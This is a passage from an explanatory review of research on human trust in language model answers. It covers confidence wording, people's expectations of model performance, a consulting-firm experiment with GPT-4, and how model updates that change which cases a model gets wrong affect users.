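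A second experiment varied the models' explanations by stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and used three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies contained only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

People were more confident after longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with none). A new version that gave longer explanations might therefore gain more trust without being more accurate, though Steyvers and colleagues didn't compare versions.

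### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People were less confident when the model said it was unsure, which suggests choosing the wording to fit the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the best rule was to use "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the ratings for which the wording already fit. People's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

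The simulation slightly overstates the remedy's benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same ratings. GPT-3.5's average ECE across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.203 and its average AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer, which is a harder problem. In one published example, GPT-3.5's response began by expressing doubt about the correct option, A, and ended by giving D as the answer.

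The better judgments also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants read the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they didn't have better answers to replace them with. Someone with a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague could benefit more from the wording.

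People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. Their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others.

The remedy also depends on token probabilities, which most users can't see. Basing the wording on a model's stated confidence instead might help less, since Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence correlates only weakly with token probabilities on individual questions.

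### From one answer to the next question

Users also have to decide which questions to give a model, often after seeing only a few of its answers. People also judge each other's abilities from limited evidence. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, whom you might also expect to construct sentences well.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people inferring from a language model's answer to one question how it would do on another. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law and logic puzzles.

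Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. It predicted these revisions with an AUROC of 0.81. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

People could make reasonable inferences from a model's answers and still be wrong about how it would do on other questions. Llama 2 70B answered a question about consumer spending correctly and then got a simple sum wrong. It also correctly tracked the players' positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identical problem.

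Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a better model can lead to worse decisions. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user sees that Model 1 is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, but she assumes that Model 2 can do all three. With 100 questions of each kind, she gets 100 right answers from Model 1, and 200 right and 100 wrong from Model 2. If a wrong answer does her more harm than a right one does good, she is worse off with Model 2.

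To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's answers. Let $b$ be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and $y$ the outcome. The score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief is at least $t = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, the same relation as between Kalai and colleagues' penalty and their confidence threshold. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have had, and used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. The table shows four of their eight models.

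| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people expect too much of them.

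The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average of $1-b$ over the questions a model got wrong, where $b$ is people's confidence in the model's answer. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would have had about 62% confidence, on average, in the answers it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca.

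Dividing by the highest possible score also hides the benefit of making fewer mistakes. Suppose Alpaca gets 60 questions out of 100 wrong and GPT-4 gets 20 wrong, and people rely on 61% of Alpaca's wrong answers and 62% of GPT-4's. They would act on about 37 wrong answers from Alpaca and 12 from GPT-4. The data therefore support the narrower claim that people were about as bad at anticipating GPT-4's errors as those of much weaker models. The survey also didn't tell participants which model they were judging, so they couldn't adjust their expectations to its reputation.

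### Consultants with and without GPT-4

In both of these experiments, people only estimated how good the answers were or answered quiz questions. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied professionals doing realistic work. The article appeared in a journal in March 2026, but the experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

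The 758 participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half completed 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was useful for this work. The other half used figures and interviews to solve a business problem. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to get it right. Within each half, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used it after training in how to write prompts.

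| Task and measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence rating | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their work better, and those who had done worse on an earlier test gained the most. On the business problem, 65% of all those who used GPT-4 were right, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The article's abstract gives this drop as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points.

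Consultants who used AI solved the business problem less often than those who didn't (65% versus 84%), but their answers were rated more coherent. Those trained to use the AI had the highest coherence ratings and the fewest correct answers, and took about 30% less time than those without AI. The drop from 84% to 65% is too large to be due to chance, but the 11-point difference between trained and untrained users could be, since each group had only about 120 people.

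The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study rarely knew more than the model, so following it did little harm to their accuracy. Most of the consultants, however, could have solved the problem themselves, so relying on GPT-4 made them less likely to answer correctly.

The experiment can't show how often this happens in a consultant's work, because the researchers chose the problem for being hard for GPT-4. A newer model might well solve it. But the consultants would then need to learn where the new model fails, and their experience with GPT-4 might mislead them.

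### When an update moves the errors

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when an upgrade changes which cases a classifier gets wrong. A classifier chooses a label, such as "defective" or "not defective".

In one example, a doctor uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She has no way of knowing this and may make wrong decisions about some of those patients.

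The *compatibility score* measures how much of the old version's correct behaviour an update keeps:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}.$$

The score is 1 minus Sheng and Lu's negative flip rate, so a score of 1 means no new errors. The upgrade they studied, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, scores 0.707 on MMLU-Pro.

The score treats all new errors alike, but an error hurts a user only when she relies on the system's answer. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define *local* compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it, so the same update can be compatible for one user but not for another.

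### A game with a faulty assistant

The researchers tested the effect on people with an online game, which they also describe in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Players sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's label or give up any reward to get the right one. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

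Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average, since $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example those that were both blue and square. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the game assigned the true labels at random.

Halfway through, two groups of players got different updates, each of which raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In the first group, Marvin still made mistakes only on objects it had got wrong before. In the second, it made mistakes on objects it used to get right. The first group did better than players whose Marvin was never updated, and the second group did worse.

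A made-up example with the same rewards shows why. Out of every 100 objects, 20 are blue squares, and the old Marvin gets exactly those wrong. The player accepts Marvin's labels on the other 80. The new Marvin gets 15 objects wrong, either all among the blue squares (a compatible update) or all among the other 80 (an incompatible one).

| Situation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
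|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, after relearning | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

A player who keeps her old habits after the incompatible update loses almost all her earnings. She accepts 15 wrong labels and pays for 20 labels that Marvin would now get right. The update's compatibility score is $65/80 \approx 0.81$.

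### Relearning, and gains large enough to make up for it

The loss lasts only until the player learns where the new errors are. In the experiment, the players' results fell after the update and then stabilized again.

Whether the update leaves her better off depends on how long she keeps using it. In the invented case, she loses 3 cents per object while she keeps her old habits and gains 0.2 cents per object after relearning, so she needs 15 later objects to make up for each one she handles the old way. With 75 objects left, as in the real game, she would come out ahead only if she relearned within about four objects. The finding that an incompatible update hurts may therefore be partly due to the length of the game. In a job that lasted for years, even a slow learner could recover the loss, unless further updates kept changing where the errors occur.

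A large enough gain in accuracy makes relearning unnecessary. If a new version is right with probability $a$, someone who accepts every label earns, in cents per object,

$$4a - 16(1-a) = 20a - 16.$$

When $a$ is above 0.96, this exceeds the 3.2 cents she earned with the old version. A version with 99% accuracy would earn her 3.8 cents per object even if she had no idea where its errors were. The required accuracy rises with the cost of a mistake. If a wrong label cost a dollar, the new version would have to be right more than 99.2% of the time.

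Upgrades that improve accuracy slightly but change which questions the model gets wrong are therefore the most likely to leave users worse off. Many of the upgrades described earlier fit this description, including the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on SuperGPQA.

### Asking the developer to keep old answers right

Bansal and colleagues measured how compatible updates are when developers do nothing to make them compatible. They trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifiers had a higher AUROC in every case, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

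At the lowest score, an update keeps only 40% of the old version's right answers, so it can be more accurate overall only if the old version was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it could have improved even if accuracy fell.

The researchers' remedy is to change what the new classifier learns from. Ordinary training minimises a penalty $L$ for errors. They add a second penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right:

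$$L_c = L + \lambda D, \qquad D = \begin{cases} L & \text{if the old version was right,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a new error counts twice as much as an old one. The first increases in $\lambda$ made the updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could lower accuracy considerably. Yan and colleagues later used a similar approach for image classifiers.

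*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. The results varied greatly between users. One method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

Explaining the changes to users is another option, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with frequent updates, or that developers could always summarise what had changed. They also suggest showing the system's confidence, which Marvin did not do. Players could have avoided even the first new error if Marvin had shown low confidence on exactly the objects it got wrong, but not if it had shown the same confidence for every object.

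### What may differ with language models

The version comparisons described earlier, including *MUSCLE* and Xu and Wu's study of GPT models, counted changed answers but did not test users. They show that language model upgrades create the kind of new errors that hurt Marvin's players. To repeat the game with a language model, researchers would have to let people learn one version's weaknesses, switch them to the next version, and record how many wrong answers they accepted before they adjusted.

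Relearning would probably be slower with a language model than in the game. Marvin's errors depended on two or three visible features, and players saw the result after every object. A language model's errors follow no such simple rule, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right. People also missed many wrong answers when Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked them to check.

Other findings suggest that users lose less from an upgrade. Their old habits of trust can mislead them after an upgrade only if those habits worked before, and participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Such users lose little from an upgrade, and they gain if it raises accuracy. The people who stand to lose most have used one version for the same work long enough to learn where it fails. Even they may adjust quickly if the new errors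 are easy to see, since people in Vafa and colleagues' survey revised their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.
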